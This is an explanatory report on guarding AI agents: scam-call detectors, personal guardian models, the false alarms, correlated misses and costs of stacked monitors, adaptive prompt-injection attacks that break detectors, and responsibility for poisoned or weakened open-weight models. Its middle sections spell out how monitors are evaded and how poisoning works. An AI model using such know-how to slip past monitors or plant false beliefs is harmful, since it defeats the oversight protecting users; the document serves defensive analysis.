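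South Korean phone companies have published more. KT launched a scam call detector in January 2025 and two months later reported an accuracy of 90.3%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. The figure covers 1,528 flagged calls, so about 1,380 warnings were right and 148 were wrong. Some of the wrong ones interrupted ordinary calls about bills. The figure leaves out scams that raised no warning, so it can't be used to work out the miss rate. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* criticizes KT for not reporting how often it mistook a legitimate call for a scam.

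KT matched 392 of the flagged calls to a police blacklist or to callers posing as police or prosecutors. It multiplied 392 by the average loss in a Korean phone scam, about 41 million won, and announced that it had prevented 16 billion won in losses. That figure assumes that all 392 people would otherwise have paid.

LG Uplus, a rival, made a bolder estimate. GSMA's *device vishing and anti-deepvoice protection*, a case study from the mobile industry's trade body, reports that the company's detector found over 5,500 calls using synthetic voices in its first month and credits the technology with preventing 290 billion won in losses. If the estimate covers only those calls, it works out to nearly 53 million won per call. The estimate is hard to believe, as it also equals 45% of South Korea's phone scam losses in the first half of 2025.

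National statistics are a better test. Korean losses were 854.5 billion won in 2024 and reached 642.1 billion in the first half of 2025 alone, when the KT and LG Uplus detectors were already running. Cases and losses began to fall that October, after the government had adopted a broad plan in August and opened a joint police unit in September. Digital Today reports that over the next four months, cases fell 25% from a year earlier and losses fell 22.4%. By September 2026 the decline had lasted ten months and losses were down 43%, according to Money Today's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* (2026), which credits AI detection together with emergency blocking of criminals' phone numbers. AI warnings may have contributed, but the timing suggests they weren't enough on their own.

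Independent tests have mostly used general-purpose models, so they don't measure the commercial products directly. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that language models often recognised texts with a suspicious link, such as a false toll notice, but flagged too many harmless messages and struggled with scams that develop through replies. Google's feature targets these conversational scams. The company has since moved some phones to a stronger model to catch job and romance scams, but has not published how much better it performs.

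A scam detector must also warn the victim before they transfer money. Waiting for more evidence can make it more accurate but leaves the victim less time to act. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) showed that useful predictions are possible before a call ends, but the English test calls were scripted and used synthetic speech. The experiment also did not measure how long the detector took to react after the first fraudulent sentence. The paper advises against blocking calls automatically, because mistakes would cut off legitimate ones.

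### When the victim doesn't believe the warning

The effect of a single warning may not last through a long call. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) compared one general warning with a language model's warnings at successive stages of a simulated scam. The single warning raised suspicion only briefly, while the staged warnings kept it high when the caller applied pressure or asked for money. But the participants knew the conversation might be fraudulent, so they were already more suspicious than a real victim would be.

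Some scam victims reject warnings even from their own family. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026) analysed posts on Reddit and the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba about scams on older people. In 2,705 of 3,979 posts (68%), the older person resisted correction or stayed involved with the scammer. People whose parent hung up on the scammer at the first warning have little reason to post, so the true share is probably lower. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% did not know they were being defrauded.

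Companies in South Korea have started sending scam-call warnings to others besides the victim. In April 2026, SK Telecom introduced a feature that alerts family members to a suspected scam call, according to the OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026). In October, LG Uplus began passing its alerts to Woori Bank, which then monitors the customer's transactions more closely. If the bank sees a suspicious transfer, it can contact the customer or ask for further proof of identity, according to The Korea Times' *LG Uplus, Woori Bank team up to spot voice phishing calls* (2026).

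The link to the bank looks like the most promising of these measures because the bank can delay a payment without first convincing the victim. But an identity check won't stop a genuine customer who wants to pay the scammer. The delay also gives the bank some power over a customer's money based on a prediction that may be wrong.

People can also protect themselves without a detector. ConsumerAffairs' *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* repeats the usual official advice to hang up, call the relative back on a number you already have, and agree on a private family phrase in advance. Calling back works however good the cloned voice is, whereas a detector has to keep up with each new cloning program. It is hard to remember to call back, though, because scammers create panic to stop people from thinking carefully. A phone that reminds its owner to do so could therefore help even if it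 can't tell whether the voice is real.

### Gwern's Guardian Angels

Scam detectors look for the same patterns in everybody's calls. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025, revised June 2026) instead proposes a separate model for each person, trained to share that person's values. The essay describes a great-aunt who stopped answering her phone because of scams and let her daughter screen everything. Gwern worries about being in the same position within a few years.

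The proposal works roughly as follows:

1. A developer starts with a model trained on very varied text, without the uniform assistant personality of commercial chatbots.
2. The developer trains it on the person's emails, chat logs and other writing until it can predict what they would say.
3. When the model is unsure what the person would want, it asks, and then trains on the answer so that it need not ask again.
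4. The model screens incoming messages and supervises other agents on the person's behalf. Eventually it should need to ask only a few hard questions a day.

The last step is meant to prevent the approval fatigue that leads users of coding agents to accept almost everything. The continual training in the third step is unusual, since most assistants keep their weights fixed and load notes about the user into each conversation.

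Gwern thinks such a model would be harder to hijack. A chatbot serves anyone who writes to it, so almost any instruction could be legitimate for some user. A model acting for one person can check whether that person would really send their passwords to a stranger in Russia. It can then treat text in an email as its owner would, as information rather than orders. Gwern presents this as speculation and planned to explore a first prototype in summer 2026, trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own writing.

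The argument is most convincing for absurd requests. It is weaker for the forged supplier email, because an office manager does sometimes send contracts to suppliers. People also fall for scams, so a faithful copy of somebody's judgement might repeat their mistakes. Continual training on the owner's mail adds another risk, because a patient scammer's messages would become training data, and the scammer could try to use them to plant a false belief in the model's weights.

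Gwern also insists that a guardian must steer its owner only in ways that come from the owner. That rules out much of the manipulation that Gwern expects from chatbots, whose companies earn money from subscriptions and advertisements. But the victim of a romance scam wants to send the money. The guardian could object that losing a life's savings conflicts with the person's more settled values, but it would then have to decide which of its owner's wishes count. *Design Sketches*, from the research organisation Forethought, leaves more room for disagreement. It describes a related idea, an AI coach that asks probing questions and pushes back where that would help.

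### The assistant that knows too much

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised an objection to personal models in a 2025 conversation with the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh. People like assistants that know them well and can use other services, but Altman worried that an attacker might trick such an assistant into handing over what it knows. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Personalized AI Raises Privacy Concerns* quotes his example of a person who discusses their health with an assistant and then asks it to buy something. The shop should not learn about the illness. Altman said a spouse usually knows which secrets to keep from whom, but models "don't really do this very well yet".

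Gwern would presumably reply that a model trained on one person's values learns this discretion. That might reduce careless leaks, but it makes a successful attack worse. An ordinary assistant can shop without access to the medical folder. If the medical history is in the model's weights, no permission setting can withhold it from one task, and anyone who copies the weights also gets the history.

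The phone's scam detector largely avoids this problem because Google designed it only to warn its owner, not to act for them. A caller who fooled it could make it miss the scam or raise a false alarm, but could not make it send anyone the owner's messages. A person might therefore be safer with two systems, one that reads everything but can only give warnings, and another that can act but has access to very little information.

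### Who controls the guardian, and who gets one

A guardian can only protect its owner by reading their private conversations, so the owner needs to know who else can use what it reads. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and processing calls on the phone itself keeps their contents out of that business. But Google still decides what the model looks for, and an update could make it search for political opinions or requests for an abortion.

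States also have an interest. LG Uplus identifies customers whose phones have contacted criminals' servers, gives the data to the police, and sends staff with the police to visit likely victims. Many of those customers are probably grateful, but a government could use the same arrangement to find people it wanted to question for other reasons.

Control also includes deciding which callers never trigger a warning. KT planned to reduce false alarms by extending its list of trusted numbers. Commsrisk suspects that businesses and governments will want to influence such filters so that their own unwanted calls still get through.

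Gwern would put personal models on dedicated cloud servers with protected hardware that users can check through attestation, partly because US law gives people less protection for records they hand to a company. A start-up funded by subscriptions would run them, and its founders would keep control. This avoids relying on advertisers, but users would still depend on the founders, who would control the software that handles their most sensitive data.

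The price would exclude most people at first. Gwern argues that a good guardian should cost more than $1,000 a month in 2026, partly because training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as reading it, and suggests selling it first to executives and researchers. Gwern also cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. If the price fell as fast, a $1,000 guardian would cost about $37 a month after three years, though attackers' costs would fall too.

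Google's Scam Detection costs nothing extra but needs a fairly recent phone. For calls, Google's help page lists Pixel 6 and later in the United States and Pixel 9 and later in 12 other countries. Google has also announced an extension to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. KT offers its detector free to customers of any Korean phone company. Turkey is not among the countries Google lists, and Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* that research on scam calls has concentrated on English and other well-resourced languages. Their public dataset, the first for Turkish, contains only 100 conversations.

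Someone also has to turn on the call feature, which Google leaves off by default because people expect a phone call to disappear when it ends, whereas text messages stay on the phone anyway. That is a reasonable choice for privacy, but people who have trouble with phone settings may never find the switch. A relative can turn it on for them, but not every older person has one who will.

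## How many guardians are needed, what they cost and how they fail

The forecast of 100 security agents for every working agent came without a calculation, but a rough one is easy to make. It depends on how often a guardian misses an attack, how often it raises a false alarm, how much it reads and what the reading costs. The round numbers below are illustrative, and measured figures come with their sources.

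### Rare attacks and constant alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one action in 100,000 is an attack, and a guardian misses 1% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. The company faces one attack every ten days, and the guardian lets one through about every 1,000 days. It also raises about 100 false alarms a day, or 1,000 for every real attack. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take one person more than eight hours a day. Testers of Claude Code refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests, so this person might well approve a real attack.

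If b is the share of actions that are attacks, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

(1 − m)·b / [(1 − m)·b + f·(1 − b)].

Here 0.1% of alarms are real. A guardian that missed nothing would barely raise that share. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to one in 100,000.

*StepShield* (2026) applies the same formula to a language model that judges agents' behaviour. The judge caught 95.4% of the bad cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the good ones. Bad cases made up 8.1% of the test, so 60% of its alarms were real. Bad cases are far rarer at a company whose agents mostly do routine work. If one case in 100,000 were bad, the same judge would raise almost 5,900 false alarms for each real one.

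Detectors differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 small detectors that screen what an agent's tools return. The test replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, so every alarm was false. Some detectors raised none, while the worst flagged 78.5% of the results. One gave its highest possible score to the message "Password updated." Another, which flagged 30.1% of the results, would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because a typical task involves three or four tool results and one alarm is enough to stop it.

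Two newer detectors flagged none of the 339 results, but with a sample that small, their actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 0.9%, or almost 90 false alarms a day in the illustration. To show with reasonable confidence that a rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless examples without a single false alarm.

Stricter limits on false alarms also make detectors miss more attacks. With false alarms held to 1%, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu found that PIGuard's training data contained more than 1,000 inputs from the first benchmark. The best detector on agents' tool results had been trained on similar material. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that another open detector, at the same 1% limit, caught none of a set of difficult injections. A company therefore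 learns little from a detector's published score until it tests the detector on its own agents' data.

Extra guardians add false alarms. If any guardian can hold up an action, and each independently flags 1% of harmless actions, three guardians together flag about 3% and 100 flag about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The company could require several flags before blocking an action, but more attacks would then get through.

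### When guardians miss the same attack

Companies use several guardians in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three guardians each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose 30% of each guardian's misses have a cause common to all three, such as a kind of attack that was absent from everyone's training data. Then 3% of attacks get past all three for that reason, and the independent misses add only 0.03% (0.07³). The combined miss rate is about 3%, or 30 times the first estimate, and adding more guardians with the same weakness would not bring it below 3%.

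Software engineers ran into correlated failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a vote among their outputs decides each answer. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way, and their programs failed together more often than expected by chance.

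Language models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so the three best models may not provide three independent checks. These were exam questions, though, and the results may be different for detecting attacks.

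*WARD* (2026) introduces a detector for agents that browse the web. Existing guards caught a much smaller share of attacks when the attacks were written to fool guard models. The new detector still caught nearly all of these in its developers' own tests, because they had trained it on such attacks.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared misses on 560 agent actions that a guardian should block. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of them. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A common cause behind about 46% of each model's misses would produce that overlap, so the 30% in the illustration may be too low for two models from one company. Pairing models from different companies helped little. A layer of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text missed 13.4% on its own, more than either Claude model. But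 the rules and one of the Claude models together missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected from independent errors.

Some of the overlap between models may exist because certain attacks are hard for any model to recognise, and Yang could not determine how much. Nobody in the test adapted their attacks to the guardians. The rules were not written for cloud systems, and they missed 52.9% of the bad actions in a set about them. Adding a different method therefore helps only where that method works reasonably well by itself.

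A guardian can also differ from the others by examining something other than the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic detects jailbreaks using both a classifier that reads the conversation and a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than a second classifier's did, and the combination of probe and classifier beat either one alone.

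Probes were less effective in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), which put seven safeguards around an older open model and used an automated search for jailbreaks that got past them. One guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, and another safeguard cut it to 65%. The other five, including both probes, made no clear difference. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless prompts, many of them chosen to resemble harmful ones, compared with the 60% predicted by testing each safeguard separately.

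### The price of reading everything

Gartner (2026) quotes its analyst Dennis Xu as saying that "every token is an attack surface" and advising companies to filter every input. If a guardian reads everything at one fiftieth of the working model's price, it adds 2% to the bill. A hundred such guardians would cost twice as much as the working model itself.

The table combines the illustrations for guardians that each miss 10% of attacks, independently flag 1% of harmless actions, and read everything at one fiftieth of the working model's price.

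| Guardians | Attacks missed if errors are independent | Attacks missed if 30% of misses have a common cause | Harmless actions flagged | Cost compared with the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | Almost none | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | Almost none | 3% | 63% | 200% |

With a common cause, going from three guardians to 100 stops almost no further attacks, while false alarms rise 21-fold and the cost 33-fold.

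One fiftieth is optimistic for a guardian that is itself a language model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) puts the price difference between large and small models at about tenfold. At a tenth of the price each, 100 guardians would cost ten times as much as the work they check. A guardian that rereads the whole history before each decision costs more, because over 50 steps of equal length it reads 1,275 steps' worth of text instead of 50. Reading each step only once is cheaper, but an attacker can split a harmful request into steps that each look innocent.

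Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, measured the cost of a guardian for coding agents. The guardian checks system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system, such as deleting a file. It can therefore catch a tool that does something other than what the agent asked for. The average task required 28,167 of these checks. Sending them all to a language model would have cost about $13 and taken 25 hours, but fixed rules and stored answers settled all but 7.8 of them.

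The guardian then cost a third of a cent per task. This added 38% to the cost of the models, because the agent used a cheap model and spent only about a cent. The percentage would be smaller for an expensive agent. The guardian also added 79% to the running time. A rival guardian, which called a model about 64 times per task, added 364% to the cost.

Anthropic's jailbreak detector is much cheaper. Its probe reuses calculations the protected model has already done, and sends only about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that the detector needs 3.5% of the computing of the system it replaced. An early version of the older system added 23% to the cost of running the model, so the new one may add less than 1%. In a month of real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. But only someone who runs the model can read its internal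 activity, so a customer who rents a hosted model can't build this kind of guardian.

Guardians also take time. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 0.6 seconds per check, or about 7% of the time a task takes. A hundred such checks in a row would delay each action by a minute. Running them in parallel would shorten the delay but not lower the cost.

Specialised guardians could be far cheaper. If each of 100 guardians read only the 1% of actions in its own field, such as payments or file deletions, together they would cost 2% as much as the work itself and flag 1% of harmless actions. But only one guardian would check each attack, so the miss rate would return to 10%.

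### Attackers who adapt

The figures so far assume that attackers do not react to the guardians. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested what happens when they do. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' original tests had found that almost no attacks succeeded, but those tests used fixed lists of known attacks or generic search methods.

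Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences using automated search and a competition with more than 500 people, revising their attacks according to how each defence responded. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. Four of the 12 were separate detectors, much like guardians. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, and combining detectors did not solve the problem. The researchers still recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

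Their attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing an office manager would lack, including plenty of computing power and, in the automated attacks, the detector's confidence score. Still, anyone can practise in private against a commercial guardian. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

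Models that resist the usual tests can still fall to a stronger attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the Gray Swan competition succeed less than 1% of the time on the latest Gemini models. The Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents, which worked in pairs, shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The agents tried to make the model take an unrelated but harmless action, so the model couldn't resist the attack just by recognising danger.

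The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 66% of the scenarios, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1% for the open-weight Kimi K3. Within the first 150 tries, Argon resisted every attack from the weaker Gemini models, but only 87% of those from attackers that also used Argon. A company that tests its defences against one year's models may therefore overestimate how well they will work against the next year's.

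Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the Gemini models for this test, so it doesn't show how well a guardian would have done. In a smaller test of an older Gemini model, they left those defences on, and a different attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

Fixed rules have held up better against adaptive attackers, though in fewer tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets through nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before releasing it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Checking for secrets is easier than most such jobs, because a program can find a known password more reliably than paraphrased contract terms.

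*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that limit an agent's tool calls. The rules cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with the rules in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one hand-written attack, so a stronger attacker might still get through.

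### The guardian as a target

Claude Code keeps tool results away from its guardian's judge, though this method does not fully protect a judge from prompt injection. Joos and Pradel also withheld tool results, but their judge still had to read the user's task and the agent's explanation. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other attacks, although many of the successful attacks were not clearly harmful.

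A guardian also needs access. One that checks the office manager's outgoing mail has to read all of it, and one that can withdraw permissions has some of an administrator's power. An attacker who compromises a guardian's supplier may gain the same access at every customer. The first LiteLLM compromise, for example, came through a security scanner.

Guardians can also cause damage without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, which monitors computers for attacks. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything but an error can crash the whole machine. The update made Falcon look for a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automated check had passed the update because of a separate fault in the check.

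CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many could not restart normally, and staff had to repair them one by one.

Guardians for agents could fail in the same way if one product runs in every system, has wide powers and updates often to keep up with attackers. CRN reports that Intel and CrowdStrike are exploring guardrails for agents in hardware. These would be harder for a hijacked agent to switch off, but a fault in them could also be harder to repair. CrowdStrike responded to the outage by releasing such updates in stages. A company can likewise try a new version of a guardian on a few agents first, though the rest then wait longer for protection against new attacks.

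The company also has to decide what happens when a guardian crashes. If the agents stop, a faulty update halts all their work. If they carry on unprotected, an attacker has a reason to crash the guardian.

Using several suppliers keeps one bad update from stopping everything, but it gives attackers more ways in. If each of 20 suppliers independently had a 2% chance of a serious compromise in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 33%.

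### What a sensible number depends on

Before adding a guardian, a company should count the attacks it catches that the existing guardians miss, because its accuracy alone is a poor guide to this. Yang added a set of cloud rules that cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the full system caught nothing new because the models were already catching those attacks. Yang also took each possible group of three of the four models and added either the fixed rules or the remaining model. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 actions that the three models had let through, while the fourth model caught 22.

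Rules alone are not enough, however. When Joos and Pradel removed the language model from their guardian and blocked everything its rules did not already allow, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8% of its tasks, down from 73%. Nobody had been able to list in advance everything a programming task might need. Rules work best where the limit is easy to state, and a model can judge the remaining cases.

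For the office manager's agent, one rule could let it send attachments only to known addresses, and another could require her approval for payments. A small detector could screen incoming mail, and a model could judge the few outgoing messages that the rules don't settle. Like the phone's scam detector, the model should have narrow powers, so it could hold a message but not send or change one.

That makes four checks using three methods. A large company with many kinds of agents might need hundreds of rules and specialised judges in total, so the investors' number could be right in that sense. Each action would still need to pass only a few.

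## Who is responsible when a model changes hands

The company that runs the office manager's agent can choose its own guardians, but other companies chose the training data, the model and the service behind it. Each company that receives the model takes over part of the duty to protect it, usually with less information than the previous company had.

### One model and five holders

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens of text, some of it bought from suppliers, and publishes the weights. A small firm downloads them, fine-tunes the model on business letters and compresses it. A hosting company sells access to this version under its own brand. A software company builds a scheduling agent on that service, and the office manager's employer subscribes to the agent.

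| Holder | What it can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training data, training records and weights | How suppliers collected and labelled the data |
| Fine-tuning firm | The published file's signature, if there is one, and its own fine-tuning data | What the developer trained the model on |
| Hosting company | The file it received and the requests on its servers | How the firm altered the model |
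| Agent builder | The service's answers and the agent's tools and permissions | Which model gives the answers |
| Employer | What the agent did in the company's accounts | Almost everything else |

Even the developer may lack information about the data. Batzolis and colleagues say that the people who collect it should give the people who train the model records of its origin, consent documents, bias assessments and a summary of the contents. Nobody outside checks that these records are complete before training starts, and later tests can't fully make up for gaps in them.

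A firm that fine-tunes a model usually can't inspect the data it was originally trained on. In May 2026, RedMonk analyst Stephen O'Grady surveyed 40 models that were not closed and found that none qualified as open-source AI, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*.

Suppose the agent emails a contract to a stranger. The employer finds the stranger's address in its mail log. The agent builder can see what the model read and replied, and can stop the agent from sending attachments to unknown addresses. To find out whether fine-tuning made the model easier to hijack, someone has to run the same attack on the published model and the altered one. The fine-tuning firm and the host can do this because they have the altered file. The agent builder doesn't have it, and may not know which model the host has rebranded.

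The firm's own quality tests may have shown nothing wrong. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in their joint guidance on open-weight models that fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. Batzolis and colleagues also cite research in which a model seemed harmless at full precision but behaved differently once compressed. The firm therefore has to repeat its safety tests on the compressed file.

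### What passes to the organisation that downloads a model

Microsoft's Michael Scovetta announced the guidance in October 2026 (Scovetta, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*). Companies that rent a closed model often get the provider's guardrails and security monitoring with it. An open-weight model often arrives as bare files. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations that run such a model to supply these controls themselves:

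- filter what goes into the model and moderate what comes out
- restrict who may use it and how often
- keep people overseeing it
- watch for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new methods of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities

One recommendation is for a company to have several controls it can update quickly, because retraining and redistributing a model may take too long when a new attack appears. Attackers can read the same vulnerability reports as defenders.

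The advice suits a company that downloads a model and runs it for its own staff, but in the example three companies would have to share the work. The host can limit how often customers call the model, and the agent builder can limit what the agent does with the answers. The fine-tuning firm is best placed to follow news about the original model, because it knows which one it used. Unless their contracts assign these tasks, each company may assume that another is doing them.

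Contracts also determine who pays. The law firm Cooley points out in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that many hosted services offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, which companies running open-weight models themselves may lack. Those companies may therefore have to bear losses from harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory answers as well as from copyright claims.

Microsoft and NVIDIA have a commercial interest in the spread of open models, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run them. Their advice to downloaders is still sound, because nobody else can filter requests on a downloader's servers. But filtering doesn't repair a model whose training data was poisoned.

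Model developers can make the downloader's job easier by publishing safeguards alongside the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that although anyone can switch these off, other companies can build them into products. On 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners for testing models and reducing their risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the tools use the same list of risks as the October guidance.

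### What EU law requires of each holder

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for the makers of models and the makers of systems built on them. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* defines a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission is reviewing that threshold.

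A common estimate of the number of training operations is 6 × weights × training tokens. For the example model, this gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴, enough to count as general-purpose but below the higher threshold. The 13-billion-weight model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment took only about 2 × 10²² operations to train, too few to count as general-purpose.

Makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and give certain information to companies that build on their models. Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

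These duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about protecting models against physical, human and AI-related risks, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

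Article 55 does not define "adequate", for example by naming one of RAND's security levels. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The security duty has less to protect once a developer publishes its weights, though the developer can still guard the original files against tampering.

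Few of these duties reach the other companies in the example. If the developer chose a free and open-source licence, Article 53(2) exempts it from giving the fine-tuning firm technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. The fine-tuning firm does not automatically have to document its changes as a model maker would. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies that modify a model take on a model maker's duties only in exceptional cases.

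Since July 2026, companies that build on a general-purpose model, including the agent builder, have been able to complain to the European Commission if the model's maker withholds required information or neglects security. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) does not accept anonymous complaints and covers only the makers of these models. The fine-tuning firm probably doesn't count as one, so the builder could not use the channel against it even if the fine-tuning caused the leak.

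Regulators also divide the chain. The AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority supervises the agent, because a company other than the model's developer built it. If the developer had built both, the AI Office would normally handle both, as the European Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Investigating the leaked contract might therefore require the two regulators to share information.

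The employer could take on a maker's duties without intending to. The Act treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk, so if the office manager starts using her scheduling agent for that, her employer may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The previous provider then loses its obligations but has to cooperate and supply the necessary information, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. The agent builder would find it hard to supply information that the host never gave it.

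The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay gives the companies that make and use such systems more time to arrange who will pass on which records.

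### Voluntary standards

Companies can also adopt standards that cover more of the chain, such as NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. According to siliconsandstudio's *The Model You Downloaded*, the framework's companion profile for generative AI lists "Value Chain and Component Integration" as a separate risk category. This gives a company a reason to question its suppliers, but it doesn't oblige the suppliers to answer.

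EN 304 223, a standard from the European body ETSI, has 13 principles for AI security in five phases. One phase is a model's retirement, which most other frameworks leave out and which is easy to neglect in a long chain. If the developer in the example withdraws its model, the host can go on selling the altered version for years. Batzolis and colleagues note that someone may be able to extract training data from old weights, and that forgotten access keys may still work. They describe the standard as high-level guidance that does not analyse each stage separately, so the five companies would still have to agree on who does what.

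### Early decisions and late evidence

Batzolis and colleagues compared the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard for AI. They assigned 33 provisions to stages of a model's life and separated those that shape decisions, such as which data to use or how to align the model, from those that produce evidence, such as documents, logs and incident reports. Ten of the 11 provisions for data and training shape decisions, while all 22 for later stages produce evidence.

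A company can therefore meet every later requirement with a model whose training no outsider has checked. Any poisoning will already have affected the weights by the time a regulator sees the paperwork. The host and the agent builder would produce evidence about a model that neither of them trained.

Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting depends on judgement, and the result is a little too neat. They count two of the Act's rules for general-purpose models among the 11 early provisions, but elsewhere say that these rules produce evidence. They also go too far in saying that enforcement is absent at the early stages, since the AI Office is now demanding summaries of training data.

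Still, a summary won't reveal most poisoning. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment would be less than one ten-millionth of the example model's training data. Batzolis and colleagues suggest that the formal assessments now done before release should also cover data and training. An assessor could check, for instance, whether the developer can trace each document to its supplier. That might not catch the poison, but once someone found one bad document, it would help the developer find the rest.

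### Liability and the power to fix a fault

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the example, this would make the developer liable for poisoned training data, the fine-tuning firm for safeguards it weakened, the host for swapping the model, and the agent builder for granting excessive permissions. Each would then have a financial reason to do the checks that only it can do. If the employer bears the loss instead, it can do little except change suppliers, and it may not know which one to replace.

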